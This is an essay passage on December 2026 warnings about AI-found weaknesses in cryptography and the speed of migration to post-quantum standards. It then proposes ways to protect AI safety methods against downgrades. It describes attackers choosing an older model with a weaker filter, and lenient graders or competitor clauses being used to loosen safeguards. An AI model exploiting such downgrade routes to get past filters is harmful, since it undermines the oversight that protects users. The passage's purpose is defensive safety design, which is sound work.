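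On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged everyone responsible for national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to new cryptography, saying that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that a joint statement by the NSA and two other government offices that day was calmer, finding no immediate and widespread threat. The two statements are compatible because replacing cryptography takes years and the attacks may improve in the meantime. The next day NIST (2026) also told organisations to speed up, starting with their riskiest systems, and said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

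Anthropic and OpenAI published their own statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. The post-quantum standards don't share these weaknesses. The companies had planned to finish moving their own systems to these standards "several years out", but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027 and to move critical systems earlier.

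If the companies succeed, they will finish three and a half years before the first federal deadline and less than three years after NIST published the standards. Agencies that wait until the end of 2030 will finish more than six years after publication. The companies have fewer old systems and fewer people to consult than the agencies do, but they could set such an early date mainly because NIST had already chosen and tested the replacements. Los Alamos had a similar advantage when its first design failed. The companies' date is still only a plan, and they depend on suppliers to meet it.

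Other companies may move faster too. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) lists eight companies that supported the government's call, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. Those three make major browsers, so they could set a date for rejecting old algorithms, as browser makers did with SHA-1. If they don't set a date, their support would be more like NIST's early advice.

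Neither the government nor the companies have named the affected algorithms. Secrecy makes it harder for attackers to reproduce the discoveries, and operators can move to post-quantum standards without knowing the details. But an operator who can replace only one system this month can't tell which is most exposed. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that making major upgrades in a panic is expensive, and that the government should brief cryptographers and let them explain the problem. He also wants the government to speak through NIST instead of the NSA, which breaks codes as well as protecting them.

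The latest dispute is about whether the research should continue. In an update on 7 December, Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA has already made AI companies stop their cryptographic research and has proposed rules for future work. Restrictions might keep a dangerous method from spreading, but Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that adversaries could make similar discoveries anyway. A body that can stop this research can also indirectly prevent algorithms from being replaced, since nobody will replace one without evidence that it is weak. An AI company's managers would have the same power over its current alignment technique if they could cancel tests of it.

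### Protecting safety methods against downgrades

An AI project that makes its safeguards easy to replace also makes it easier to replace them with worse ones. Managers might restore an older, more permissive model when customers complain about refusals. An old model with weaker filters might also still be available to users. Suppose 95% of requests go to a model whose filter stops 99% of harmful ones, and the rest go to an old model whose filter stops 90%. If harmful requests were spread evenly, the filters would stop about 98.6% of them. But people trying to cause harm can choose the old model, where the filter stops only 90% of their harmful requests.

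A rule that makes safeguards easy to add but hard to remove solves only part of this problem. In 2015, attackers steered connections past strong algorithms that were still available. The project also needs a rule about the weakest combination of safeguards anyone can use. It could set a minimum level of protection, measured by tests, and require full review of any combination below it. Staff could still switch freely between methods above that level.

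The review of a change should not depend on whatever the change would weaken. The web's old negotiation check had this flaw. If a project wants to replace a strict safety grader with a more lenient one, the lenient grader's scores are poor evidence that the change is safe. A separate team should run tests that neither grader influenced.

Policies that refer to competitors can produce another kind of downgrade. When a browser and server negotiate a connection, the less capable of the two limits its strength. Similarly, a clause like the one in OpenAI's framework about rivals with weaker safeguards could let the least careful developer lower the standard for the others. A minimum that applies whatever competitors do would prevent this, but a company might lose business by keeping to it.

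The project still needs a way to go back quickly when an update fails. OpenAI improved GPT-4o by returning to an earlier version. Staff could keep the most recent version that passed all current tests ready to restore, and give it an expiry date. After that date, they could keep it for research but would have to test it again before offering it to the public.
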